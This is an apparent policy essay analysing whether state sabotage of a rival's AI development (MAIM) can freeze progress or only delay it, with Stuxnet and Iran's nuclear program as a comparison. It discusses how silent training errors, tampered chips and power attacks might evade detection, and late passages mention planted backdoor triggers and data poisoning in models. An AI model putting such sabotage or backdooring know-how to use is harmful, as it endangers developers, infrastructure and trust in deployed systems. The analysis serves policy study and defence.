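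In another respect, AI developers are better placed than the weapons engineers, who had no real explosion to compare their simulations with. A developer can test an unfinished model at any time, and would quickly notice if it could no longer do arithmetic. A small shortfall in performance is much harder to interpret. Developers predict a large model's performance from smaller ones, and if it scores 62 on a test where they expected 65, the cause could be poor data, a bad setting or a wrong prediction. The small errors in country B's run would cause this kind of shortfall. The more the errors hurt the model, the sooner B's engineers would start looking for them. Symantec doesn't know whether a modern counterpart to fast16 exists.

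### Weights and checkpoints

If an attacker deleted a training run's checkpoints, the developer would lose all progress since the last copy the attacker missed. Engineers would discover the loss when the run next had to restart after a fault, which would be within a few hours at Meta's rate of faults, and they would suspect an attack or a serious mistake by a colleague. Developers can guard against this cheaply by keeping copies on a disconnected system, even though a checkpoint is several times larger than the finished weights because it also contains working values that training needs.

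Altering a checkpoint would be harder to notice. Developers can detect changes by recording a short digital fingerprint of each file when they save it and comparing it later, since any change to the file produces a different fingerprint. This check can't reveal an error already in the model when it was saved, so it protects stored copies better than it protects the training run.

### Chips, power and water

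The University of Maryland and Sandia estimates of data-center size come from Clancy and Naugle (2026), in *AI Sovereignty*, who model how countries build AI capability and how rivals might degrade it. They treat capability as the product of chips, electricity, water, data and skilled workers, and follow these inputs from a single server cabinet to a data center to a whole country. A shortage of one input leads to investment, which takes effect after a delay that differs by input. Each country tries to expand its own supplies and may try to reduce its rival's. The model is a diagram of causes and effects without numerical simulation, so it can't estimate how much capability an attack would remove. Clancy and Naugle leave poisoned data and tampered chips for later versions.

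The model implies that a saboteur should aim at whatever the rival is short of. Suppose country B has enough chips for ten training runs a year but only enough electricity for six. Destroying a third of its chips would still leave enough for six runs, so at first B could do as many as before, while cutting its electricity by a third would leave enough for only four. If Qian is right that China has plentiful power and too few chips, destroying chips would do more damage there than cutting power.

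Clancy and Naugle apply their method to 11 large AI data centers, using Epoch AI's figures from early 2026. The sites draw about 4,700 megawatts in total, ranging from 189 at Google's Omaha site to 751 at Project Rainier. Rainier's figure rises to 856 megawatts with an average allowance for cooling and other overhead. Clancy and Naugle estimate cooling water by multiplying each site's power by 0.61 liters per kilowatt-hour, an average for specialized AI data centers. They report Rainier's use as 458,110 liters without naming a period, but the calculation gives liters per hour at full power, or about 11 million liters a day. Omaha would need about a quarter as much. Actual use could differ a good deal because sites cool their chips in different ways.

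The only Chinese site on the list, Alibaba's in Zhangbei, draws almost as much power as Microsoft's in Georgia (474 megawatts against 506) but has less than 40% of its computing power. An hour-long power cut in Zhangbei would therefore interrupt much less computing than one in Georgia, although China has less computing power in total.

A failure of power or cooling would trigger alarms within minutes, and the chips would have to shut down before they overheated. The developer would keep its checkpoints but lose the hours or days needed to restore the site, and possibly some equipment. According to Help Net Security, cyberattacks on power and cooling controls leave less evidence of who was responsible than a physical strike. A single failure could pass for an accident, since data centers have outages, but a third in one month would prompt an investigation.

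Tampering with chips before delivery could reduce a rival's computing for longer, because advanced chips are hard to replace. Rare faults scattered across many chips would resemble those that Meta and Google recorded, and the developer would remove the affected chips, as it already does with faulty ones. If a whole delivery failed in the same way, engineers would soon compare serial numbers and suspect the supplier, whose other customers might stop buying. There appears to be no confirmed public case of a state tampering with AI chips. A built-in remote shutoff would raise different questions.

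### People

Cyber sabotage can waste the time of a rival's engineers, though it can't remove them. Clancy and Naugle note that very few people know how to design and train frontier models, and that companies have offered some of them pay packages worth hundreds of millions of dollars. If 50 such people spent two months looking for a bug that didn't exist, the developer would lose more than eight person-years of work, plus any computing time used. Albright believes that fast16 could also have caused quarrels within the weapons team as its members tried to solve a nonexistent problem.

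Clancy and Naugle add that a rival could use propaganda to stir up local opposition to data centers and the power and water projects that serve them. This could delay construction without anyone breaking into the developer's systems.

Engineers who expect sabotage may also waste time even if none occurs. A developer whose training run stopped eight times a day could not investigate every stop as a possible attack and would have to choose among them. A government that openly threatened sabotage might therefore slow a cautious rival a little before damaging anything. Its own developers would have the same problem if the rival made the same threat.

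## What sabotage did to Iran's nuclear program

Nobody outside the target country can measure what fast16 did to the engineers' calculations. Stuxnet, which came later, is much better documented because it broke centrifuges that inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) counted every few months. Since then, explosions, a blackout, the killing of a leading scientist and two rounds of bombing have also disrupted Iran's nuclear program. Iran is therefore the best evidence of how a government responds when foreign states keep sabotaging a technology it considers vital.

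### Stuxnet at Natanz

Natural uranium contains less than 1% uranium-235, the kind that sustains a chain reaction. Most power reactors use uranium enriched to between 3% and 5%, and bombs need about 90%. Iran enriches uranium in centrifuges, tall cylinders that spin uranium gas very fast to separate lighter atoms from heavier ones. Each centrifuge enriches the gas only slightly, so engineers connect 164 of them into a group called a cascade and run dozens of cascades at once. Iran's main enrichment plant is at Natanz, about 155 miles south of Tehran.

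The IR-1 centrifuges at Natanz broke often even without sabotage. *Did Stuxnet Take Out 1,000 Centrifuges at the Natanz Enrichment Plant?* (Albright, Brannan and Walrond, 2010) cites officials close to the IAEA who put normal breakage at up to 10% a year. Stuxnet took over the controllers that set the centrifuges' speed. It occasionally changed the speed, which strained the machines, and hid the change from the operators. Its makers seem to have wanted more centrifuges than usual to break over many months, with no obvious sign of an attack.

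Security researchers discovered Stuxnet in June 2010, after it had spread to computers far from Iran. Neither the United States nor Israel has acknowledged making it. Officials described the program to The New York Times in 2012, but spoke anonymously because the work was highly classified and parts of it were continuing. The Atlantic Council's copy of the article is titled *Obama Order Sped Up Wave of Cyberattacks Against Iran*.

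### The inspectors' figures

In November 2009 Natanz had 8,692 centrifuges installed, the most up to then. By the end of January 2010 Iran had disconnected 11 cascades in the newer of its two working halls. Albright and colleagues infer that Iran replaced about 1,000 broken machines in that period. At the normal failure rate, a plant of that size would have lost about 220 in three months.

The number of centrifuges in use and the amount of uranium they produced moved in opposite directions. Jones (2011) calculated monthly output from the IAEA's reports in *The Pleasures of Self-Deception*. The cascade counts come from Jones and from Albright and colleagues.

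| Period | Cascades enriching around the end of the period | Uranium enriched to 3.5%, kilograms a month |
|---|---|---|
| February to May 2009 | 30 | 53 |
| June and July 2009 | 28 | 57 |
| August to October 2009 | 24 | 57 |
| Late November 2009 to January 2010 | 23 | 78 |
| February to April 2010 | 24 | 81 |
| May to early August 2010 | 23 | 80 |
| August to October 2010 | 29 | 91 |
| November 2010 to early February 2011 | 31 | about 90 |

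Output rose because Iran got about 75% more from each centrifuge than it had in 2009. *Performance of the IR-1 Centrifuge at Natanz* (Albright and Walrond 2011) attributes this gain partly to the machines that kept running, which were mostly in the older hall and may always have been the better ones. When Iran brought the damaged hall back into use, output per machine fell again, and by August 2011 it was about a fifth below its peak. Albright and Walrond also mention aging machines, poor manufacturing and lasting strain from Stuxnet, but say the data are too general to separate these causes.

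Jones concluded that the cyberattack had not set Iran back. His upper limit on the loss, which assumes that output falls in proportion to the number of cascades, is about four months. That limit is useful, but rising output doesn't prove there was no loss. If Iran had kept 30 cascades running from December 2009 through August 2010 at the output per cascade it achieved with 23, it would have produced about 220 kilograms more, or nearly three months' production. The idle machines were probably worse than average, so the true loss was probably smaller.

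The link between Stuxnet and the breakages is partly circumstantial. President Ahmadinejad admitted in November 2010 that software had caused problems in a limited number of centrifuges. But a month later, Albright and colleagues could not confirm that Natanz used the equipment the malware targeted. USIP's *Iran's Nuclear Setbacks* lists other possible causes, including badly made parts, material shortages and the plant's complicated control system. Stuxnet is the most likely cause of most of the 1,000 failures, though nobody knows exactly how many it caused.

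### Five years, two years, or nothing

The security company Kaspersky Lab thought Stuxnet might have set Iran back five years or more, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Did Stuxnet help rather than hinder Iran’s nuclear program?*. The Obama administration internally estimated a delay of 18 months to two years, but some experts inside and outside the government doubted that estimate. In February 2011, Albright's institute judged that the attack had delayed the centrifuge program at Natanz in 2010 and slowed its expansion, but had not delayed the buildup of enriched uranium, Iran Times reported. The political scientist Jon Lindsay, quoted by the Cato Institute, found "only a temporary slow-down in the enrichment rate". Jones estimated a delay of four months at the very most.

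These estimates differ partly because they measure different things. Jones counted uranium, and Albright's institute looked at centrifuges as well. The White House estimated progress toward a weapon, which depends on what Iran would otherwise have built. David Sanger, the reporter who revealed the internal estimate, told WGBH (2012) that nobody would ever know whether Iran would have developed far better centrifuges in the meantime. He said Iranian managers fired people and took machines offline while they looked for the fault. Such losses hardly show up in inspection reports. But the estimate of 18 months to two years came from the government that ran the operation, and outsiders cannot test it.

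The strongest argument that Stuxnet had a lasting effect is that Iran had limited materials for building centrifuges. Albright's institute thought Iran might have had enough for only 12,000 to 15,000 IR-1 centrifuges. About 9,000 were already installed and roughly 1,000 more had broken in ordinary use, which left enough for another 2,000 to 5,000. Replacing the 1,000 that Stuxnet destroyed would then have used up between a fifth and a half of Iran's reserve. On this view, the lasting effect depended largely on sanctions, because without the shortage Iran could have made more centrifuges.

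Barzashka (2013), in *Are Cyber-Weapons Effective?*, argued that Stuxnet may have helped Iran. She found no setback in the IAEA's figures, though she conceded that the program might have grown faster without the attack. In her view, the attack made Iran protect its plants more carefully, which made later cyberattacks harder, and the belief that the program had suffered badly let it advance quietly. The security argument is plausible, but the argument about quiet progress is weaker, since the IAEA kept publishing Iran's output and the United Nations, the United States and the European Union tightened sanctions between 2010 and 2012.

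A policy brief from Harvard's Belfer Center concluded that Stuxnet probably cost its attackers more than it cost Iran and was relatively ineffective. The attack did not halt the program. According to the Cato Institute, Iran's low-enriched uranium grew from 839 kilograms in 2008 to 8,271 in 2013.

### Hardening

Fear of air strikes explains Iran's best-known protected site, the Fordow enrichment plant, much better than Stuxnet does. The plant is inside a mountain near the city of Qom. Jones notes in *Cyber Attack, What Cyber Attack?* (2011) that construction began in secret, in violation of Iran's agreement with the IAEA. Iran revealed the plant in September 2009, after it came to believe that Western governments had found it. The Iranians had not discovered Stuxnet by then, so the plant was not a response to it, and a mountain is no defense against malware.

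Sabotage is a likelier reason for Iran's later moves underground. In July 2020 an explosion and fire destroyed about three-fourths of a newly opened centrifuge assembly plant at Natanz, according to The Intercept's *Israel May Have Destroyed Iranian Centrifuges Simply by Cutting Power* (2021). Two months later Iran announced that it would build a replacement in the mountains nearby. An attack in June 2021 damaged a workshop for centrifuge parts at Karaj, west of Tehran, and in 2022 Iran moved that work to the underground halls at Natanz. Iranian officials may also have wanted protection from bombs, but they had left both sites above ground until the attacks.

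Better security did not keep saboteurs out. On April 11, 2021, a blackout hit the underground plant at Natanz, apparently because an explosion had knocked out its power supply. Kim Zetter, the journalist who runs Zero Day, explained in *Sabotage at Iranian Nuclear Plant Was Likely Meant to Permanently Damage Centrifuges* that engineers can restore electricity quickly, but centrifuges have to slow down gradually and a sudden stop can shake them apart. Albright suspected that this had happened. Outsiders can't tell whether stronger computer security had pushed the attackers toward explosives.

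Iran also kept many more centrifuges than it was using, but it had started doing so before it noticed anything wrong. At Natanz, 24 of the 54 cascades were enriching in November 2009, and 31 of 53 were in February 2011. By late 2013 Iran had about 19,000 centrifuges installed and was running roughly half of them. Idle machines made it easier to replace broken ones and gave Iran something to trade in negotiations. In its 2015 agreement with the United States and other powers, Iran gave up the use of about two-thirds of its centrifuges.

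### Acceleration

Iran first enriched uranium to nearly 20% in February 2010, just after the worst losses at Natanz. This probably wasn't a response to the sabotage, because Iran apparently didn't yet know that anyone had attacked it. It said it needed fuel for a research reactor in Tehran, and talks about obtaining that fuel abroad had broken down a few months earlier. Iran also had an ordinary reason to plan more advanced centrifuges, since the IR-1 was a poor machine. Albright and Walrond say the IR-1's failures helped explain the decision to build better ones, and Stuxnet may have added to those failures.

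Diplomacy slowed the program far more than any malware had. Iran froze parts of it under an interim agreement in November 2013. The 2015 agreement limited enrichment to 3.67% and the stockpile to 300 kilograms, and Iran shipped more than 11 tonnes of low-enriched material abroad. Sabotage may have made Iranian leaders more willing to negotiate, but its effect is hard to separate from that of heavy sanctions on oil and banking. The United States left the agreement in May 2018 and restored its sanctions. Iran began enriching above the limit in July 2019, so the program was already accelerating before the explosion at Natanz a year later.

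The sequence over the next two years makes a stronger case that sabotage contributed:

| Date | Event | Iran's response |
|---|---|---|
| July 2020 | Explosion at the centrifuge assembly plant | Plans for a new hall in the mountains |
| November 2020 | Gunmen or a remote-controlled weapon killed the nuclear scientist Mohsen Fakhrizadeh | Within days parliament passed a law requiring enrichment to 20%, which began in January 2021 |
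| April 2021 | Blackout at Natanz | Within a week Iran was enriching to 60% |

President Rouhani called the move to 60% an answer to his enemies' malice, and the government said it would install 1,000 additional, more powerful centrifuges. But talks on restoring the 2015 agreement had opened in Vienna five days before the blackout, and higher enrichment also gave Iran more to bargain with. It seems likely that Iran would have raised its enrichment level eventually anyway, and that the blackout determined when and perhaps by how much.

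The jump mattered because most of the work of making bomb material comes early. Jones estimated in March 2011 that Iran would need 61 days to enrich part of its stockpile into enough material for one bomb, including 49 days to get from 3.5% to 20%. By June 2025 Iran had 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60%, which is even closer to bomb grade.

### Retaliation

After Stuxnet came to light in 2010, hackers damaged companies that had no known part in it. On August 15, 2012, malware called Shamoon erased data on about 30,000 computers at Saudi Aramco, Saudi Arabia's state oil company. Oil production continued, but the company had to replace much of its office equipment. From late 2011 to 2013, hackers repeatedly flooded the websites of American banks with traffic, which kept customers from using them. In 2016 US prosecutors charged seven Iranians over the bank attacks, which they said had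 affected 46 financial institutions on at least 176 days and cost tens of millions of dollars.

Iran has denied involvement, but governments and security researchers generally blame it for the attacks on both Aramco and the banks. Its motives are less certain. A leaked 2013 National Security Agency briefing described the bank attacks as retaliation for Western actions against Iran's nuclear sector. Unlike most claims about motive in this case, this one was based on intercepted communications. For the Aramco attack, the briefing pointed to an April 2012 attack that erased data in Iran's own oil industry, and suggested that Iran had learned from it. Iran also had new grievances in 2012, when the European Union stopped buying its oil, a global payments network cut off Iranian banks, and Saudi Arabia offered to make up the missing oil. Any of these could have prompted attacks on an oil company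 and banks without Stuxnet.

War on the Rocks warned that people should doubt confident claims that an operation did or didn't cause blowback, because what is easy to measure often isn't what matters. That warning applies to the sabotage of Iran's nuclear program, where the evidence that it contributed to the bank attacks is fairly good and the evidence for Aramco is weaker. If the sabotage did contribute, the attackers chose targets that were easier to reach than the agencies that made Stuxnet.

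### From sabotage to bombing

After fifteen years of sabotage, Israel and the United States still saw a need for military force. Israel bombed Iran's nuclear sites from June 13 to 24, 2025, and the United States struck three of them on June 22, according to the IAEA's report of November 13, 2026. President Trump said the program was "obliterated". According to the newspaper Asharq Al-Awsat (2026), the campaign destroyed or badly damaged all of Iran's enrichment plants, except possibly one.

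The exception is a plant at Isfahan that Iran told the IAEA about on June 12, 2025. Inspectors had planned their first visit for the next day, but the bombing began that day. *IAEA unable to verify Iran's uranium stockpile* (Weiss, 2026) reports that diplomats suspect the plant is in a network of tunnels that the attackers also hit, but inspectors don't know its exact location or condition.

The International Atomic Energy Agency withdrew its inspectors from Iran at the end of June 2025, and Iran suspended cooperation with the agency in July. A new inspection arrangement, signed in Cairo that September, allowed visits to undamaged sites, including a research reactor in Tehran, according to Castanet's *UN watchdog hasn't been able to verify Iran's stockpile*. Later that month the United Nations restored its sanctions on Iran, and in November Iran declared the arrangement void.

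The United States and Israel began a larger war on February 28, 2026, and hit nuclear sites again. Iran attacked commercial data centers in the Gulf in the first days of the war. The heaviest fighting ended in April, but negotiations on limiting the nuclear program had not started by mid-November, according to The Business Times' *Iran extends shutout of nuclear work with US war deadlocked* (2026). Trump suggested on November 12 that he didn't need a deal to end the war.

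Inspectors still cannot account for 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60% or 8,599.6 kilograms enriched to lower levels. Castanet reports that the 60% material would be enough for up to ten bombs if Iran enriched it further. In June 2026, IAEA head Rafael Grossi said the "widespread impression" was that this material was still near the Isfahan plant, according to The Times of Israel's *UN agency can't confirm Iran hasn't diverted nuclear material from peaceful activity* (2026). Inspectors have recently visited only the Bushehr power plant. In September 2026, the IAEA's board referred Iran to the UN Security Council for the first time in 20 years, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take 'steps' towards inspections* (2026).

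The missing information is not evidence that Iran is building a bomb. Iran denies that it wants one, and it would struggle to enrich more uranium with its known plants in ruins. The bombing probably set back its ability to produce enriched uranium far more than Stuxnet did. But it also ended inspections that had taken place almost daily, so the attackers now know much less about the program than they did when they decided to bomb it.

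Israel's bombing of the Osirak reactor in Iraq on June 7, 1981, raised the same question of whether delaying a weapons program is worth strengthening a government's resolve to pursue it. The attack destroyed the reactor, and Iraq never completed another that could make plutonium for a bomb. But Osirak was poorly suited to that purpose and subject to international inspection. The historian Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer argued in *Revisiting Osirak* (2011) that the attack led Saddam Hussein to commit to a secret weapons program based on enriched uranium. The Gulf War interrupted that program in 1991, before Iraq had finished it. Defenders of the attack reply that Saddam already wanted a bomb, and that a working reactor in 1991 would have made Iraq more dangerous. They may be right about his intentions, but the program after 1981 was larger and better hidden than the one before it.

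### A centrifuge plant and an AI project

An AI data center resembles Natanz in several ways that would matter to a saboteur. Both contain thousands of expensive machines that depend on industrial controls and steady power, and some of those machines fail every week without any attack, so sabotage could pass for ordinary failure. Both also depend on parts that the owner may be unable to buy freely. Iran was short of the special steel for its centrifuges, and China is short of advanced chips, so destroyed equipment would be hard to replace even with enough money. Iran also produced more enriched uranium from fewer centrifuges, partly by operating them better. DeepSeek's R1 showed that AI developers can also get more from limited hardware, though better software can't fully make up for missing chips.

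Iran spent years accumulating its enriched uranium and can't copy the stockpile, whereas a developer can copy a finished model's weights. AI development also moves much faster. Jones put the damage at Natanz at four months at most, which was a short interruption in a program decades old but would be more than half of the present American lead in AI.

A state agency ran Natanz and could move its work into a mountain at public expense. Private companies own most of the leading AI projects, and they have to justify such spending to their investors. They also rent out much of their computing to customers who would notice an interruption, and their engineers can leave for a competitor and take their knowledge with them. Sabotage could therefore discourage one company more easily than a government, but it might do little to slow the national effort as a whole.

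Iran did nearly all its known enrichment at Natanz and Fordow, while American AI work is spread over many laboratories and data centers, so wrecking one site would stop only part of that work.

International inspectors counted Iran's centrifuges and weighed its uranium, yet analysts with access to their reports still disagreed by years about how long one attack had delayed the program. Nobody inspects AI data centers this way. A government that sabotaged a rival's training run would have to guess at the effect from the models the rival later released, without knowing how good they would otherwise have been.

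## Whether sabotage can freeze a rival's AI progress or only delay it

Sabotage freezes a rival's progress if repeated attacks undo the rival's gains as fast as it makes them. Over a year, the attacks would have to set the rival back twelve months. If they do less damage than that, the rival still reaches each level of capability, but later. The difference matters for MAIM because a government that expects only a delay may accept it and continue its program, as Iran did.

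### Building a delay from its parts

An attack on a training run ruins some of the training already done. Engineers then need time to find out what happened, and more time to repair or replace what the attackers damaged. The developer gets some of this time back if it has clean checkpoints, and if other sites can go on with the work:

Delay = training at risk + diagnosis + repair or replacement − time saved by checkpoints − time saved by other sites

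Nobody has published measured values for these terms in a real attack. The table uses assumed ones for three attacks on a 90-day run.

| Case | Training at risk (days) | Diagnosis | Repair or replacement | Saved by checkpoints | Saved by other sites | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Run stopped openly | 45 | 10 | 4 | 44.5 | 5 | 9.5 |
| Run silently degraded | 62 | 21 | 2 | 20 | 0 | 65 |
| Power equipment ruined | 45 | 0 | 365 | 44.5 | 243 | 122.5 |

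In the open attack, saboteurs halt the run on day 45 and delete every checkpoint they can reach. The developer keeps a daily copy on a disconnected system, so it loses half a day of training on average instead of 45 days. Its engineers take ten days to find how the intruders got in and four more to rebuild the software. Four days after the halt, a second site with half the computing power takes over, and it does five days' worth of training in the remaining ten. The delay is slightly more than a tenth of the original schedule. If the engineers could not be sure they had removed the intruders and needed 60 days rather than ten, the developer would lose about five weeks even with the second site running.

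In the silent attack, errors begin on day 20 and engineers notice them on day 62. They spend three weeks looking for the cause and two days fixing it, then restart from the day 20 checkpoint. They lose 65 days, about the same as the two months that country B lost in the example of small errors. If they could not tell when the errors began, they would have to restart from day one and lose 85 days. The close tracking of training that MIRI describes could reveal the errors much sooner. If the engineers noticed after one week, the delay would fall to 30 days, most of it spent looking for the cause.

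If the engineers never noticed the errors, they would finish on time with a weaker model. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* gives a rule of thumb that ten times as much computing power is worth a lead of one to two years. By that rule, if the errors wasted a quarter of the run's computing power, the model would be about 1.5 to three months behind where it should have been. The rule compares the computing power of whole countries, so it is only a rough guide to a single run.

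In the third case, an attack ruins the transformers at a site that holds a third of the developer's chips. The chips survive but have no power for the year it takes replacement transformers to arrive. The developer moves its run to its other sites, and if its progress is proportional to its computing power, it loses four months. The rule of thumb gives a loss of two to four months. The developer could lose less progress by taking chips from its paying customers, but it would lose revenue.

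The long wait for equipment makes this kind of damage expensive. In a financial model of data centers, the Carnegie Endowment (2026) found that the time a site takes to get power affects its returns more than energy prices or tax incentives do. Owners therefore have a strong reason to keep spare transformers or their own generators, which could cut the year to a few weeks. OECD's *US AI Datacenters Face Chinese Espionage and Sabotage Risks* (2025), a partly AI-generated entry in a database of AI incidents, summarizes a report warning that attacks could disrupt American data centers for months. This is compatible with the third case but only weakly supports it.

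Cyberattacks that destroy equipment also tend to reach only part of it. MIRI notes that Stuxnet probably hit about 11% of the centrifuges it could have affected. A single piece of malware would have more difficulty reaching chips in different buildings, with different designs and owners, and operators who noticed it spreading could turn off the power. By the rule of thumb, losing 11% of its chips would delay a developer by roughly three to five weeks.

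### Repeating the attack

A saboteur who wants to freeze a rival's AI progress has to keep attacking. If each successful operation delayed the rival by two months, for example, the saboteur would need six successes every year, or twelve attempts if half of them failed.

It would also have to prepare several operations at once. In the earlier example, country A needed 9.3 months to break into B's data center if AI sped up only the search for flaws, and 4.8 months if AI also halved the rest of the work. To attack every two months, A would need four or five break-ins in progress at any time in the slower case, and two or three in the faster one. The best-known attacks on Iran's nuclear program came only about twice a year even in 2020 and 2021, and most of them didn't rely on malware. *Against racing to AGI* adds that severe, targeted cyberattacks have been rare even in wars involving the leading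 cyber powers.

The victim also learns from each operation, repairing the flaw, checking its files more often and keeping more copies. If the first operation delays the project by two months and each later one by half as much as the one before, the total delay never exceeds four months. In general, if the first operation causes a delay of d months and each later one causes a fraction r of the previous delay, the total can never exceed d/(1 − r) months.

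| Share of its effect that each operation keeps | Delay in year one (months) | Delay in year two | Limit for all operations ever |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 3.9 | 0.1 | 4 |
| 75% | 6.6 | 1.2 | 8 |
| 90% | 9.4 | 5.0 | 20 |
| 100% | 12 | 12 | None |

The table assumes six operations a year, and only its last row shows a freeze. Even if each operation is 90% as effective as the one before, the rival makes more than two months of progress in the first year and seven in the second.

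The halving is an assumption, and the decline could be slower. Attackers learn too, and a country with better AI models may find new flaws as fast as its rival repairs the old ones. Developers also keep replacing their hardware and software, which introduces new flaws. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* lists the viability of repeated sabotage as an open question, since each side's improving defenses might eventually leave the other with no methods that work, and no public evidence settles it.

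Four months is a significant loss at the present speed of AI development. Several organizations estimate how long a task AI models can complete, measured by the time a skilled person would need. In 2026 Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reported that this length was doubling roughly every four months. AISI put the doubling time at 4.2 months for tasks assembled by METR, a research organization that tests AI models, and the forecasters Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead put it at 4 to 4.5 months in their *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*. At four months per doubling, a rival left alone for a year would go from one-hour tasks to eight-hour ones. A rival that lost four months of that year to sabotage would still reach four-hour tasks, while a frozen rival would stay at one-hour tasks. The delayed rival would remain one doubling behind where it would have been until it made up the lost time.

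These calculations treat the rival country as a single developer, but China has several strong ones, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Zhipu. If the best is two months ahead of the second, sabotage that delays the best by six months sets the country back by only two, because the second developer's models then become the country's best. A saboteur would have to hit all the strong developers, so with four of similar strength, six operations a year against one developer would become 24.

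### What sabotage leaves intact

A project that loses a training run still has its researchers, who know which methods worked. They can begin the next run with a better design, and much of the knowledge they need is in published papers that sabotage can't destroy. For this reason, *Against racing to AGI* argues that deterrence is unlikely to halt AI progress permanently, even if it slows the most advanced systems for a while. Progress in algorithms and chips doesn't depend on any particular data center. Developers may also learn to spread training over many smaller sites, and could eventually pass today's frontier without a giant data center.

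Suppose an attack destroyed 90% of a country's AI chips and somehow kept it from replacing them, while better algorithms cut the computing power needed for any given capability by two thirds every year. After about two years, the remaining chips would be enough to train the model that the country had been about to build. By then a rival that had kept all its chips would be far ahead, but the attack would only have delayed the country's own progress.

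Weights are even easier to save than chips. A developer that feared an attack could copy its best model to a safe place beforehand. Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* makes this point about a hypothetical treaty under which the United States and China could destroy each other's data centers if either cheated. The cheating country could copy its weights and algorithms just before it lost its data centers, and would then start the race to rebuild with an advantage.

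A developer that lost every copy of its best model could download an open-weight model and would not need to repeat the pre-training. Based on Epoch AI's estimate of how far open-weight models lag the frontier, a leading American developer could resume from a model about four months older than the one it lost. A country can also recover by stealing weights, which Wildeford and Delaney think China could probably do.

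A sabotaged developer could use open weights to replace its finished models, but not the chips it needs to train the next one or serve customers. It would also have to trust a model that someone else had trained, possibly in the country that had just attacked it, and triggers planted in a model are hard to find. The four-month figure also depends on companies continuing to publish their best work, which they could stop doing at any time.

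Downloaded weights are useful partly because so much development now happens in post-training. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* points out that a large pre-training run might be fairly easy to sabotage, but that if modest post-training of an existing model could produce a dangerous capability, rivals would have little warning and little chance to prevent it. A government trying to freeze a rival's progress would also have to stop this smaller work, which could move between data centers much more easily.

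### Wildeford and Delaney's case and the reply

*Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, an essay by Wildeford and Delaney, argues in part that the effects of sabotage may not last. A country can rebuild a destroyed data center and move its training elsewhere in the meantime. Cloud computing, decentralized training and algorithmic work make AI development less dependent on any one place, and a determined government could put a military project underground. The essay also describes how the United States could reject MAIM by hardening its projects, hiding their progress, and promising massive retaliation for any attack. Wildeford and Delaney call this risky, but not obviously riskier than MAIM without agreed thresholds. They are more cautious than their title about whether sabotage would succeed, saying that attacks may fail and that nobody knows much about how they would work.

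Hendrycks and Khoja hope MAIM can hold off destabilizing projects "for some years", until governments can move to a form of deterrence that is easier to verify. They do not claim that sabotage would work forever.

A commenter who defended MAIM beneath Wildeford and Delaney's essay wrote that governments would have to work to keep AI projects vulnerable as the technology changed. They could agree to keep their computing in a few large sites, for example, or threaten to attack a rival that began building a large underground data center. The same commenter argued that stealing a rival's weights is a kind of sabotage under MAIM, since it narrows the gap between the two countries. On that view, the thefts that Wildeford and Delaney count against MAIM would partly serve its purpose.

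Both sides therefore accept that sabotage is temporary, but they disagree about how long its effects could last. A delay of "some years" would be hard to achieve. If the first operation delayed the rival by two months, each later one would have to cause about 92% as much delay as the one before it for the total ever to approach two years. The threat of sabotage can deter a rival for longer than the attacks themselves can delay it, since a government that believes it will fail may never try. But a government that expected a delay of four months at most would have little reason to give up superintelligence.

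Hendrycks and Khoja argue that the threat of sabotage would divert a rival's resources from research to defense. This argument is stronger than it first appears because the diversion does not depend on successful attacks. If guarding against sabotage slows a rival by a tenth, the rival loses 1.2 months of progress every year for as long as the fear lasts. After a little over three years, it has lost more than four months, which is the most the halving attacks could delay it. It would still progress at nine-tenths of its former speed.

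### When a delay could be long

A long delay is most plausible when a country has only a few large sites, can't replace lost chips and no longer trusts its own systems. Delaney counts any delay of six months or more as a success in his 25% estimate for MAIM, and he thinks the delay could be much longer. He also notes that computing is currently very centralized, and that defending it would take time and money, which might let China catch up.

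Concentration could be an even greater weakness for China. CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel* predicts that Beijing will pool its scarce chips into clusters of 100,000 or more so that at least one Chinese laboratory can train models close to the American frontier. If one such cluster held half of China's AI chips and an attack destroyed them all, the rule of thumb implies an immediate loss of four to seven months. The loss could be larger because the remaining chips might be too scattered to train one very large model.

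How quickly China would recover from such a loss depends on new supplies. If it started with 100 units of computing power and added 50, 75 and then 112.5 over the next three years, it would have 337.5 units without the attack and 287.5 after losing half its original stock. The shortfall would shrink from 50% to 15%, a delay of only one or two months by the rule of thumb. If new supplies stopped, the shortfall would remain 50%. A saboteur seeking a lasting delay would therefore have to disrupt the supply of chips as well as the data centers, which Hendrycks and Khoja think powerful states could do. Export controls already limit China's purchases, so it would have more trouble than the United States replacing its losses. But the calculation assumes that malware ruins the chips, and malware that stops chips working for a while is much more likely than malware that ruins 100,000 of them.

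Loss of trust could last longer than physical damage. Delaney suggests that China might plant hidden code in American training runs, or merely claim to have done so, and that the United States might then be afraid to use its own models for sensitive work. A false claim would take almost no effort to make but could be very hard to disprove, since a hidden trigger may have no visible effect until someone uses it. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs* gives this some support, though only for simple triggers in small models.

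Distrust of hardware would be even harder to resolve. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) warns that a national project built with today's components could contain Chinese parts designed for surveillance or sabotage. Moving the supply chains to the United States would take years. If Americans found one tampered part, they might have to choose between continuing with equipment they distrusted and waiting for replacements. This is probably the best argument that a single operation could delay a project by years, because the victim would impose most of the delay on itself.

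But distrust would not necessarily stop progress. A general might refuse to let a suspect model help plan military operations while the company that built it kept using it to write software and design its successor. The loss would then fall mainly on military use, which still matters because a decisive strategic advantage depends on it. A government that believed it was in a race for survival might also accept the risk of using a suspect model.

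Delaney's clearest example of an attack that could cause a delay of years is a nuclear explosion high in the atmosphere, which could damage the power grid and electronics across the United States. That would be an act of nuclear war, and no cyber operation in the published debate would have a comparable effect.

### What to measure

Drills could settle much of this dispute. A developer could plant harmless errors in small training runs, without telling the engineers, and record how long they took to notice, find the cause and return to a clean checkpoint. If they typically noticed within a week and recovered in two more, a saboteur would need about 17 successful operations a year to freeze progress. If they typically took three months to notice and two more months to recover, three operations a year would be enough, though the saboteur would still have to keep devising new ones.

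Developers could also practice moving a large run to another site. Governments could record how much of each country's computing is in its largest few buildings, how many spare transformers and cooling units the owners hold, and how long replacements take. The hardest thing to measure is whether sabotage becomes less effective when repeated. A team of friendly hackers could attack the same developer every two months for a year, and the developer could improve its defenses after each attempt. The share of its effect that each attack kept would show which row of the repetition table is most accurate.

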